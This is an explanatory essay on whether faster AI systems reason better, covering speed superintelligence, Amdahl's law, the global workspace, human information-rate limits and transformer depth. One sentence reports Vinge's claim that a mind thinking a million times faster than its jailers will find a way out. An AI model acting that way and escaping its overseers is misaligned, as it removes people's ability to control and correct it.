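# AI Speed, Communication Bottlenecks and General Reasoning

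## What the question means: speed, serial steps and bottlenecks

AI systems run on computers, which perform elementary operations millions of times faster than nerve cells fire. Some writers infer that machines will come to reason far better than people. Others doubt it, because reasoning also depends on bringing the right pieces of information together, and a system made of very fast parts can still be bad at that. They disagree about whether a speed advantage leads to better reasoning across many kinds of task or only to the same answers sooner.

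### The argument from speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the terms usually used in this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the book's definition of a speed superintelligence as a system that can do whatever a typical human mind can, only much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's passage in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic holds up, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed equal about four and a half years at normal speed.

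The case for expecting such speeds depends on serial steps, each of which needs the result of the one before it. AISafety.info's *Will AI be able to think faster than humans?* estimates that the brain performs hundreds of serial steps per second and digital computers perform billions. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a deliberately cautious estimate. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. If reproducing one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, the transistors would still be 10,000 times faster. The calculation is meant to show what physics permits, and it leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. Engineers dispute how much of a chip's clock speed a large model can use.

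In its strongest form, the argument is that a faster mind can do more than finish the same work sooner. With 10,000 times as many steps before a deadline, it can check its work, abandon a failed approach and try another, and improve its own methods. Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence (many minds working together) and quality superintelligence (a mind capable of thoughts that people cannot manage in practice). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, explains that he thinks each of these could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. The guide also gives reasons to prefer speed to numbers. A group needs a task that can be divided, and it loses time to communication. One person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side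 find it only a little sooner than one.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called fast human-level thought "weak superhumanity". He took it seriously, arguing that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers will find a way out. But he thought a stronger kind of mind would differ in more than clock speed. He raised the classic doubt about speed by asking readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" If the answer is no, extra steps help only a mind that can already build on its own results. Those who hold the opposing view explain this ability by proposing that abstract reasoning depends on selecting a little information from a great deal and moving it to where other parts of the system can use it.

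### Steps and channels

A bakery illustrates the terms. Dough has to rise before it is baked, so rising and baking are serial steps. Baking twenty trays at once in twenty ovens is like parallel computation, because no tray waits for another. Latency is the time one serial step takes, such as 40 minutes for baking. Throughput is the total work done per hour. If each oven holds ten loaves, going from one oven to twenty raises throughput from 15 loaves an hour to 300, but each loaf still takes 40 minutes to bake. Bandwidth is the most a channel can carry in a given time. If the staff pass loaves to the shop through a small hatch, and only 60 an hour can fit through, the hatch's bandwidth is 60 loaves an hour. The hatch is then a communication bottleneck, which is a channel that carries much less than the parts behind it produce.

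Language models also have steps and channels. Most are transformers, which read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses an operation called attention to bring in information from other token positions, then does further processing at each position separately. It adds its output to the vector already there. This running sum, called the residual stream, carries results from earlier layers to later ones. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It normally produces one new token, which is added to the text before the next pass begins.

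The layers are serial steps because each needs the output of the one below, while the arithmetic inside a layer is largely parallel. Within a pass, information travels through the wide residual stream. Later passes can also use the vectors that earlier passes left behind, but a layer can only use what lower layers computed. A conclusion reached at the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only through the token, which carries very little information. A model uses this route when it writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers.

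### Amdahl's law

How much does speeding up one part of a process speed up the whole? The standard answer carries the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM. Let *p* be the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, and *s* the factor by which that part gets faster. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 90 minutes of a 100-minute task are made to run 100 times faster, they shrink to 0.9 minutes and the whole task takes 10.9 minutes, which is about 9 times faster. Speeding up that part further adds little, because the remaining ten minutes cap the overall speedup at 10. The same kind of limit applies to parallel computers. If 95% of a program can run in parallel, no number of processors will make it more than 20 times faster, according to a course text from Saylor Academy.

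Amdahl's own paper has no equations and makes a narrower argument. Amdahl (1967) argued against colleagues who expected the next advances to come from connecting many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for "data management housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential by nature. He estimated that even if a special-purpose machine halved that share, the overhead would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted without nearly equal gains in sequential speed.

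Both sides of the argument about reasoning can use Amdahl's law. Someone who expects much from speed can point out that Amdahl's remedy was faster serial steps, which electronics offers. A sceptic can reply that the law applies to any part of the process that isn't sped up. If a system spends a tenth of its reasoning time moving results between its parts, and only the arithmetic gets faster, the system will never reason more than ten times faster. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, reports a similar objection by the writer Kevin Kelly about the world outside the mind. He argues that faster thought would soon be held up by slower processes, so progress would not speed up much.

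Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size. In a note printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that when the problem grows with the machine, the sequential share can become negligible. A fast reasoner could likewise take on problems that involve more calculation and use more of its speed advantage. But the gains would then be concentrated in calculation-heavy work, and we would need separate evidence that they extend to other kinds of reasoning.

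### The global workspace and Bengio's argument

The best-known account of a useful bottleneck comes from the study of consciousness. In the late 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the mind consists of many specialised processors working in parallel on tasks such as recognising faces or finding one's way. As the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2026) summarises the theory, only one coalition of processors at a time gets its output into the global workspace, a store of limited capacity that broadcasts its contents to all the other processors. Dehaene and colleagues turned this into a hypothesis about networks of neurons. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) argued that much processing happens without consciousness, but that people need consciousness to hold information for long, combine mental operations in new ways and start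 intentional action. Researchers test these claims in experiments on people. The architecture is the part of the theory that matters for the question of speed, because it has many fast specialised processors sharing one small store.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, brought the idea into machine learning. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, describes a learning system with two internal states. One, *h*, is a very large vector that summarises everything the system currently has available. The other, *c*, is a very small one:

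*c*ₜ = *C*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ)

Here *C* is a network that picks a few elements of *h*, based on the previous small state and some random noise *z*. Bengio claims that these few elements must be enough to make a true or useful statement about the world, and that this requirement shapes what the system learns to represent in *h*. For example, predicting every pixel as a pile of blocks collapses near the edge of a table is hopeless, but whether the blocks will fall off is a single, fairly predictable variable. Limiting the system to a few variables at a time pushes it to learn variables like this one.

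Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, add two steps to the argument. First, because so few elements fit into the workspace at once, an inference generally takes several rounds, which is why deliberate thought is serial and takes seconds, while habitual processing can take a tenth of a second. Second, the broadcast forces the specialists to share a code. A warning of fire has to mean the same thing to its recipients whether it came from smell or sight. One source can then stand in for another, and the system can combine its knowledge in new ways. This amounts to a claim that the bottleneck helps reasoning, which the 2017 paper offered as a theory, with suggestions for toy experiments but no results. Goyal and Bengio also allow that neighbouring parts of the brain probably communicate directly, so even in their account much of the communication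 bypasses the workspace.

### Three ways a bottleneck could matter

The word "bottleneck" covers at least three different claims here, and they lead to different predictions about faster or wider machines.

A bottleneck may set the rate of thought. In *Living Together* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence divides a system's computing power by its communication bandwidth. He estimates that a desktop computer performs 10 billion operations a second and communicates a billion bits a second, a ratio of about 10. For a person, he estimates a billion billion operations a second and roughly 100 bits a second of speech or reading, a ratio of about 10¹⁶. He compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, and they concern the channel between minds rather than the channels inside one. Still, they illustrate how a rate limit would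 work. If the channel were the only limit, doubling its bandwidth would double the useful output until some other part became the slowest.

A bottleneck may instead limit how much a system can combine at once. Adding a column of a thousand numbers requires holding only the running total and the next number, so a tiny workspace is enough and the task speeds up as much as the system does. Seating guests along one side of a table, when each cares about the position of all the others, is harder to split into small steps. Ten guests allow about 3.6 million arrangements. If a reasoner can only test them one by one, making it a thousand times faster lets it handle twelve guests in the same time, but not thirteen, which would take 1,716 times as many trials as ten. Under a capacity limit, speed helps greatly with tasks that split into small steps with compact intermediate results, but helps little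 with other tasks.

The most surprising possibility is that a narrow channel forces a system to compress, and that compression produces abstraction. Information theory has a standard way to write the trade-off. A system receives an input *X*, reduces it to a summary *Z*, and uses *Z* to predict a target *Y*. It should choose the summary that minimises

*I*(*X*;*Z*) − β *I*(*Z*;*Y*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises detail, the second rewards detail that helps the prediction, and β sets the balance. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, apply the idea to relations. Their bottleneck lets through only how objects compare, such as "same" or "different", and holds back what the objects are. Dog, cat, dog and plane, car, plane then look identical to the reasoning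 part of the system: both are ABA.

Webb and colleagues review tests of one such network, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, on rules of this type using 100 objects. When all the objects appeared in training, most of the rival networks also did well. When the experimenters withheld 95 objects from training and tested the networks on those alone, only the network with the bottleneck generalised well. It could learn a relational pattern from as few as four examples. This is good evidence that a restriction can help a small network learn a rule from little data. It is weaker evidence that narrowness itself helps, because the design controls what kind of information gets through, and a channel that was merely small might pass the wrong information. Webb and colleagues also grant that large language models, which have no such restriction, can match college students on various analogy problems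 after reading far more text than any person could. Goyal and Bengio expect built-in constraints in general to matter less as data grows. So compression may mainly help learners that have few examples.

The psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, makes the corresponding argument about people. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but listing the shortest solutions takes an enormous lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods, which use subgoals such as finishing one side, fit in a booklet. Griffiths attributes subgoals to people's limited computation, and language and teaching partly to their limited communication. He concludes that machines without these limits may lack these traits, but that this does not make them unintelligent.

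Limited capacity and compression may have a common cause. Webb and colleagues describe a model of working memory that builds scenes from reusable parts, such as "blue" and "upper left". Reuse lets the model represent new combinations, but it also makes the memories of two blue objects in different corners overlap and interfere. In this model, the reuse that allows flexible combination also keeps capacity small. A larger store would not necessarily remove the interference.

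Experiments can separate the three claims if they vary speed and width independently.

| If the bottleneck matters because it… | Faster steps, same width | Wider channel, same speed |
|---|---|---|
| limits the rate of thought | Little gain while the channel stays the slowest part | The same answers sooner, roughly in proportion |
| limits how much combines at once | Large gains on tasks that split into small steps, few elsewhere | Fewer errors on tasks that need many items together |
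| forces abstraction | No better grasp of unfamiliar material | Equal or better results on familiar material, worse on unfamiliar |

A further check is to remove the deadline. If a slow system with unlimited time gives the same answers as a fast one, the extra speed only saves time. Errors point to limited capacity if they persist however long the system works and jump once a problem involves more than a certain number of items. For abstraction, the most useful comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar material. A wider channel usually brings more parameters and more computation, either of which could improve results by itself, so a fair test holds both fixed. The test also has to train a new system with the wider channel from the start, because the claim is about learning, and widening the channel after training leaves in place whatever abstractions the system formed while the channel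 was narrow.

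## The human brain: fast parts and a slow central stage

The brain contains billions of nerve cells working in parallel, and some of them time their signals to within a thousandth of a second. Yet a person takes a few tenths of a second to choose which of several buttons to press, and nobody can consciously solve two sums at once. Psychologists have measured this contrast for decades. To find out whether speed improves reasoning, they have also compared quick people with slow ones and, in a few cases, made people quicker.

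### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, whatever the task. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They count only the differences in behaviour that matter to the task:

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

Here *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about what the person will do next, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything that led up to this moment. That remaining uncertainty is noise, such as whether a typist strikes a key in 91 or 92 milliseconds.

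An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, compared with the five or six bits it would carry if all of a keyboard's dozens of keys were equally likely. The typist therefore transmits about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. By the same method, a lecturer speaking at the recommended 160 words a minute transmits about 13 bits per second.

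Slow fingers and tongues could explain these numbers, so Zheng and Meister also looked at contests in which people take in information before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. In memory contests, people study cards or digits and recall them minutes later.

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
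| Typing English | 10 characters at about 1 bit each | 1 s | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits (about 2⁶⁵ arrangements) | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits (about 2²²⁶ orders) | 12.74 s | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 300 s | 4.9 |

The last three rows come from record holders. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister cites such results to answer critics who attribute the slow rate to the limits of finger movement. He says people take in information about as slowly as they put it out.

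Older laboratory work gives similar rates. In the early 1950s, the psychologist William Hick showed people between two and ten lamps and had them press the key that matched the one that lit up. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling added roughly the same delay. Later measurements put the rate at about 5 bits per second, or about a fifth of a second per doubling.

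To estimate sensory input, Zheng and Meister calculate how much information the eye's cones, its daylight sensors, could transmit. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, and can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives 20 × log₂(100²), or roughly 270 bits per second for each cone. One eye has about six million cones, which together could carry 1.6 billion bits per second. Rounded to a billion, that is 100 million times the rate of behaviour.

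### Disputes about the figure

Estimates of the brain's output rate vary more than the headline figure of 10 bits per second suggests. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the measured range as about 5 to 20 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister's table also includes 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They reply that many of their numbers are accurate only to within a factor of two, and that the figure for speech doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language. "Some tens of bits at most" would be a safer summary than 10.

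The input figure is less certain. It is the most that cones could transmit under ideal conditions, and Zheng and Meister note that sensory cells rarely work at capacity. They estimate that the optic nerve, which carries the eye's output to the brain, transmits at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings of guinea-pig cells. *Vision* (2025), a paper on how the brain discards most of what the eye sends it, compares about 40 bits per second of recognised visual information with roughly a megabyte per second from the retina. On those numbers the ratio is about 200,000, which is still enormous but hundreds of times smaller than the ratio of 100 million.

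Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *Nature Neuroscience* that the limit leaves out the unconscious control of movement. In Xie and Alanwar's summary of the comment, this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection therefore applies much more to the brain as a whole than to deliberate reasoning.

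More importantly for reasoning, the figure measures the decisions that come out, not the work that goes into them. A chess player who thinks hard for five minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced only five bits in 300 seconds, or a sixtieth of a bit per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, defines the rate as how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can eliminate per second. This limits how fast someone can act on a stream of new information, but not how much computation goes into each choice.

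Zheng and Meister's best evidence for a limit on thought itself is that people seem to follow one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, though a player who could examine many in parallel would have a great advantage. A shortage of neurons does not explain this limit. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many findings about simple decisions, and they estimate that the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, has enough neurons to control 5,000 fruit flies. *Vision* attributes the visual bottleneck to the amount of energy neural computation uses. That may well explain why the brain discards detail early, but a second circuit of a few thousand neurons would add almost nothing to the brain's energy use.

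Two other explanations concern how the brain organises its work. Meister suggested to The Transmitter that the brain may need its extra circuitry to reroute information every few hundred milliseconds as it switches between tasks. A driver glancing from the mirror to the speedometer, for example, needs a different ten bits each time. Zheng and Meister also discuss an evolutionary explanation, which is that early nervous systems steered an animal that could only be in one place and move in one direction, and abstract thought may have inherited an architecture that handles one path at a time. Neither idea has had a decisive test.

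### The psychological refractory period

The best experimental evidence for a serial central stage comes from tasks much simpler than chess. Suppose you hear a tone and have to press one of two keys according to its pitch, then see a letter and have to name it. You name the letter as quickly as you would without the tone if it appears a second later, but more slowly if it appears almost immediately. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

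The usual explanation, which the psychologist Harold Pashler reviewed in 1994, divides each task into perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and carrying it out. Perceiving and moving can overlap with the other task, but only one choice can go ahead at a time. If *P*, *C* and *M* are the times for the three stages and *g* is the gap between the stimuli, the reaction time for the second task is

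RT₂ = max(*P*₁ + *C*₁ − *g*, *P*₂) + *C*₂ + *M*₂

The first term is the earliest time the second choice can start, measured from the second stimulus. That choice can't start until the person has perceived the stimulus and the central stage is free. Suppose that in both tasks perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 150 and moving 100. If the stimuli are at least 150 milliseconds apart, the second choice doesn't have to wait, and the second response takes 350 milliseconds. If they appear together, the second choice can't start until the first one ends at 250 milliseconds, so the second response takes 500.

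The model also predicts that if a faint second letter takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive, the response to it comes 50 milliseconds later when the gap is long. With no gap, the response still takes 500 milliseconds, because the extra perception happens while the second task would have been waiting anyway. A harder choice delays the response by the full extra time at any gap. Pashler and others found both patterns, which is the main reason for placing the bottleneck at the choice rather than in perception or movement. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, since perceiving the second stimulus faster gains nothing while the central stage is the bottleneck.

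The evidence doesn't settle whether the central stage is strictly serial. Some psychologists propose that two tasks share a limited central capacity, each running more slowly, which can produce much the same delays. *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher et al., 2001) found that, after practice, some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay. Practice may shorten the central stage until the overlap becomes hard to see, or it may let a routine response bypass the stage. Either is less likely when someone reasons about an unfamiliar problem, because they haven't rehearsed the steps.

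If each deliberate choice occupies a shared stage for a tenth of a second or more, one pass through that stage is the natural unit of serial work in human thought. Each pass takes around a hundred times as long as a nerve impulse, which lasts about a millisecond. Comparing the switching speeds of neurons and transistors therefore leaves out most of the time a human reasoning step takes.

### Working memory: three or four items

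The central stage is also small. Working memory is the store that keeps information available while people use it. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller observed that people can repeat back about seven items, such as digits. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued that this figure overstates the store's capacity, because people silently rehearse the items and combine them into larger units, or chunks. When a task prevents both, the limit falls to about four. For example, the letters F-B-I-C-I-A-N-A-S-A are too many for most people to repeat back if they mean nothing, but someone who recognises the agencies has only three chunks to remember.

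In *The Capacity of Visual Working Memory for Features and Conjunctions*, Luck and Vogel (1997) briefly showed people a set of coloured squares and, about a second later, another set in which one colour might have changed. People were nearly perfect with up to three squares and made more and more errors from four upwards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think visual working memory has a fixed number of slots, while others think it has a limited resource that any number of items can share, so each memory becomes less precise as the number grows. On either account, people can accurately compare only a few items at once.

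A limit on memory for coloured squares need not be a limit on reasoning. *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford et al., 2005) tested reasoning more directly by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a three-way interaction, for example, the effect of one variable depends on two others. The task is hard to split into smaller steps because every variable affects how to read the rest. Accuracy dropped between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way ones. A sharp fall beyond a certain number of variables suggests limited capacity, and quicker thinking alone probably wouldn't help someone who can't hold the whole relationship in mind.

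People get round the limit by packing more into each item. Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that chess masters recall positions in chunks that novices lack. They also describe experiments with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words. Pirahã speakers can match a large set of objects one for one without error while the objects are in view, but fail when they have to hold the quantity in memory. A number word reduces the set to one item. This fits the idea that compact, abstract codes are especially useful when a channel is narrow, but it doesn't show that the narrowness produced them, since people might find number words just as useful with a working memory of forty items.

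*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) offers a theory that links the small store to the single line of thought. In this theory, as in Goyal and Bengio's, abstract symbols must mean the same thing whichever sense they came from. That requires a common hub for all the senses, and separate lines of reasoning can't pass through it at once without interfering with each other. The paper groups the refractory period with the limits of working memory and with the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets flashed in quick succession. The theory does not explain why a brain with so many neurons could not have several such hubs.

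### Do faster minds reason better?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists summarise as a general factor of intelligence, or *g*. People with higher *g* also tend to react faster. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites a review of 172 studies with 53,542 participants that found this link across many kinds of reaction-time test. The paper calls the link strong, but in its own sample of 1,176 young adults, *g* correlated at 0.43 with one speeded test and at 0.25 with another. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that *g* has in common with each test, about 18% and 6%.

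Lee and Chabris (2013), in *General Cognitive Ability and the Psychological Refractory Period*, used the refractory period to find out where the advantage of higher general cognitive ability (*g*) lies. They gave a number-comparison task to two groups that differed in average *g*. Each trial had two stimuli, each requiring its own response. The higher-*g* group was faster on the second response, and its lead doubled when the second stimulus came very soon after the first.

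The bottleneck model explains why doubling is informative. Using the illustrative times above, suppose one group needs 120 milliseconds to choose a response instead of 150. With a long gap, that group finishes the second task 30 milliseconds sooner. With no gap, the second choice has to wait for the first, so the group saves 30 milliseconds on each choice and finishes 60 milliseconds sooner. If the group were quicker at perceiving or moving instead, its lead would be the same at every gap. Lee and Chabris concluded that the advantage lies exclusively in the serial central stage. That conclusion depends on the bottleneck model being right, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligent people just have faster nerves throughout.

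The relationship reverses on harder problems. Participants in the study by Schirner and colleagues took a test of 24 visual puzzles, arranged from easy to difficult, with no time limit. Each puzzle requires finding the hidden rule behind a pattern. People with higher scores reached correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles but took longer on the other sixteen. Getting further into the test would by itself raise higher scorers' average time, but the reversal remained when the researchers compared times puzzle by puzzle.

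One explanation is that solving a hard puzzle requires a person to work out parts of the problem, hold the partial results in working memory and delay a decision until the parts fit together. Schirner and colleagues built computer models of the brain networks of 650 participants and linked them to a small simulated circuit in which two groups of neurons compete to determine a choice. When activity across the circuit was more synchronised, it reached decisions more slowly but was right more often. The biological evidence is weaker than the simulation evidence, as average synchrony between the participants' actual brain regions correlated at only 0.13 with solution time and not detectably with *g*.

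The finding rules out the simple idea that intelligent people go through the same steps as everyone else and just finish sooner. It does not show that slower brains are better, because two other things could contribute to the result. The test is multiple choice, so when weaker solvers get a hard puzzle right, more of their answers may be quick lucky guesses. Stronger solvers may also keep trying for longer because they have some hope of succeeding.

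All of these studies are correlational, meaning they compare people who already differ. Speed and reasoning could be correlated because a faster central stage gets through more steps before its intermediate results fade. Something else, such as steady attention or good health, could equally improve both. To find out what speed itself contributes, researchers have to change it and see whether reasoning changes too.

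In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert and colleagues (2018) gave volunteers nicotine, which made them process information faster but did not improve their scores on an intelligence test. Schirner and colleagues also note that people who practise speeded tasks get faster at them without improving on tasks they haven't practised. Both results count against the view that faster processing directly makes an adult reason better.

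The interventions show that the correlation across people is a poor predictor of what a change in speed would do, but they don't refute the argument from speed in general. A drug speeds people up only slightly, and nobody has tested a person thinking ten times faster, let alone ten thousand. Nicotine also affects attention, so it doesn't change speed alone. And giving it to an adult for one session can't show whether a child who thinks faster for fifteen years learns more.

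Attempts to enlarge working memory have been similarly disappointing. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled many experiments in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*. People got better at tasks resembling the ones they had practised, but there was no convincing evidence of broader gains. The training may have taught strategies for particular tasks without enlarging the store, in which case the results are weak evidence of what a larger store would do. Pencil and paper help far more reliably. Most people can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, but very few can do it in their heads. Writing gives the central stage somewhere to keep intermediate results without changing the stage itself.

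### Evidence for a global workspace in people

A single slow stage that draws on many fast specialists closely resembles the global workspace described earlier. Dehaene and colleagues developed a version for the brain, the global neuronal workspace, in which information becomes conscious when neurons with long connections amplify it and broadcast it widely. They call this sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity "ignition". Because ignition either happens or doesn't, brain activity should jump as a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, rather than just grow with the strength of the stimulus.

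Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) looked for such a jump in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*. They flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and followed it, after a variable delay, with a mask of other characters. People usually missed the digit at short delays and saw it at longer ones. Early electrical activity over the visual areas grew steadily with the delay. But activity after about 270 milliseconds, which spread across frontal, parietal and temporal regions, rose steeply at about the delay where people began to report seeing the digit. The timing also fits a slow central stage, since the broadcast starts only after about a quarter of a second of mostly parallel processing.

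The late activity might reflect what people do with a stimulus after they have seen it. Participants in these experiments have to report what they saw, and preparing a report takes attention and memory. In *Distinguishing the Neural Correlates of Perceptual Awareness and Postperceptual Processing*, Cohen and colleagues (2020) had the same people report what they saw on half of the trials and make no report on the other half. The best-known late brain wave, which researchers had used as a sign of ignition, all but disappeared when people made no report. This is a serious problem for a theory of seeing but less of a problem for an explanation of reasoning, since the workspace is supposed to hold information and prepare to use it.

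*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025, *Nature*) reported the largest test. In an adversarial test, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicts, and neutral researchers help run the experiment. The rival theory here was integrated information theory, which locates consciousness mainly in the back of the brain. The consortium showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three methods.

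Some of the workspace predictions held up. Frontal areas carried information about the category of the image, and their activity synchronised briefly with that of early visual areas. But the theory's supporters had predicted a second ignition when the image vanished, as the workspace updated its contents, and the researchers generally did not find one. Frontal areas also carried little information about some details that people plainly saw, such as which way a face was turned. A central prediction of integrated information theory also failed, because the back of the brain did not show the expected sustained synchrony.

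The missing second ignition is the more damaging result because the workspace's supporters had predicted that ignition in advance. They can still argue that participants had no reason to attend to the moment when an image vanished. If the detail was missing because the frontal areas receive only the category of a face, the workspace may broadcast a summary and leave the detail in the visual areas. A system built for reasoning might well work like that, but the workspace would then be a poor account of everything a person experiences. The consortium tested the perception of single images, so its results provide little evidence about whether people need a workspace to combine several facts.

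*Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* addresses that question more directly. It compares how stimuli that people don't consciously see affect simple, medium and complex decisions. The complex decisions required people to hold information over time, compare it with what they knew and apply a rule of inference. The researchers found no reliable influence from unseen stimuli on these decisions. They consider this consistent with global workspace theory, but also with other theories, including one in which unconscious processing runs only forward through the brain and lacks the feedback that complex decisions need. An unseen stimulus also leaves a weak trace that fades quickly, so it may fail to affect a long inference because little of the trace is left by the time the person needs it.

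## A single pass of a language model: what can be worked out without writing anything down

People can spend longer on harder problems, as the stronger solvers did in the puzzle study by Schirner and colleagues. A language model cannot do this within one forward pass. Every question, easy or hard, goes through the same layers once before the model produces a token. Mathematicians have worked out some limits on how much reasoning fits into those layers. In experiments, models often fall well short of these limits, though the best models do a surprising amount in one pass.

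### A fixed number of serial steps

A transformer with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) typically has 32 layers. Each layer has two stages, attention and then processing at each position, so the model has 64 stages in sequence. "What is 2 + 2?" and a question about the thousandth step of a simulation both go through the same 64 stages. A longer prompt adds token positions, which the hardware processes in parallel, but it doesn't add stages. Adding layers usually means training a new model.

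If such a model writes 100 tokens a second, one pass takes 10 milliseconds and one layer about a third of a millisecond. A person needs at least ten times as long as a pass to make one deliberate choice. But faster hardware does the same arithmetic and produces the same token sooner, so it improves reasoning only if the system uses the saved time for more passes.

In a model of this size, the residual stream usually holds 4,096 numbers at each position, or about 65,000 bits if each number takes 16 bits. A forward pass can therefore process a lot of information at once, but it has only a few dozen steps. This is almost the reverse of the human central stage, which processes little at once but can run as many times as a problem requires.

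### TC0 and the Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources they need, so it can help describe what can be computed in a fixed number of steps. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one output bit from its input bits. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of serial steps. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows only polynomially (for example, as *N*² or *N*³ but not as 2ᴺ, where *N* is the length of the input). These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

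One majority gate in such a circuit can decide a vote among a million people. Circuits of one fixed depth can also multiply numbers of any length, even though the method taught in school works digit by digit.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. Its main operations are weighted sums, which majority gates can compute in a fixed number of steps, however many terms there are. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier proofs of this result. It calls a problem parallel if polynomial-size circuits can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of log *N*, where *N* is the size of the input. For an input of a million bits, log₂ *N* is about 20 and its square is about 400, far less than a million. TC is the class of these problems, and the paper calls any problem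 outside it inherently serial. Its hypothesis is that many important problems in machine learning, including mathematical reasoning and the simulation of physical systems, are inherently serial, so more parallel computation alone will not solve them.

One of their examples, Rule 110, is simple enough to work through with a pencil. It acts on a row of 0s and 1s. In the next row, a 0 becomes a 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 stays a 1 unless both its neighbours are 1. Starting from a single 1, with only 0s beyond the edges, the first six rows are:

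```
0 0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 1 1 0 1
0 1 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 0 1
```

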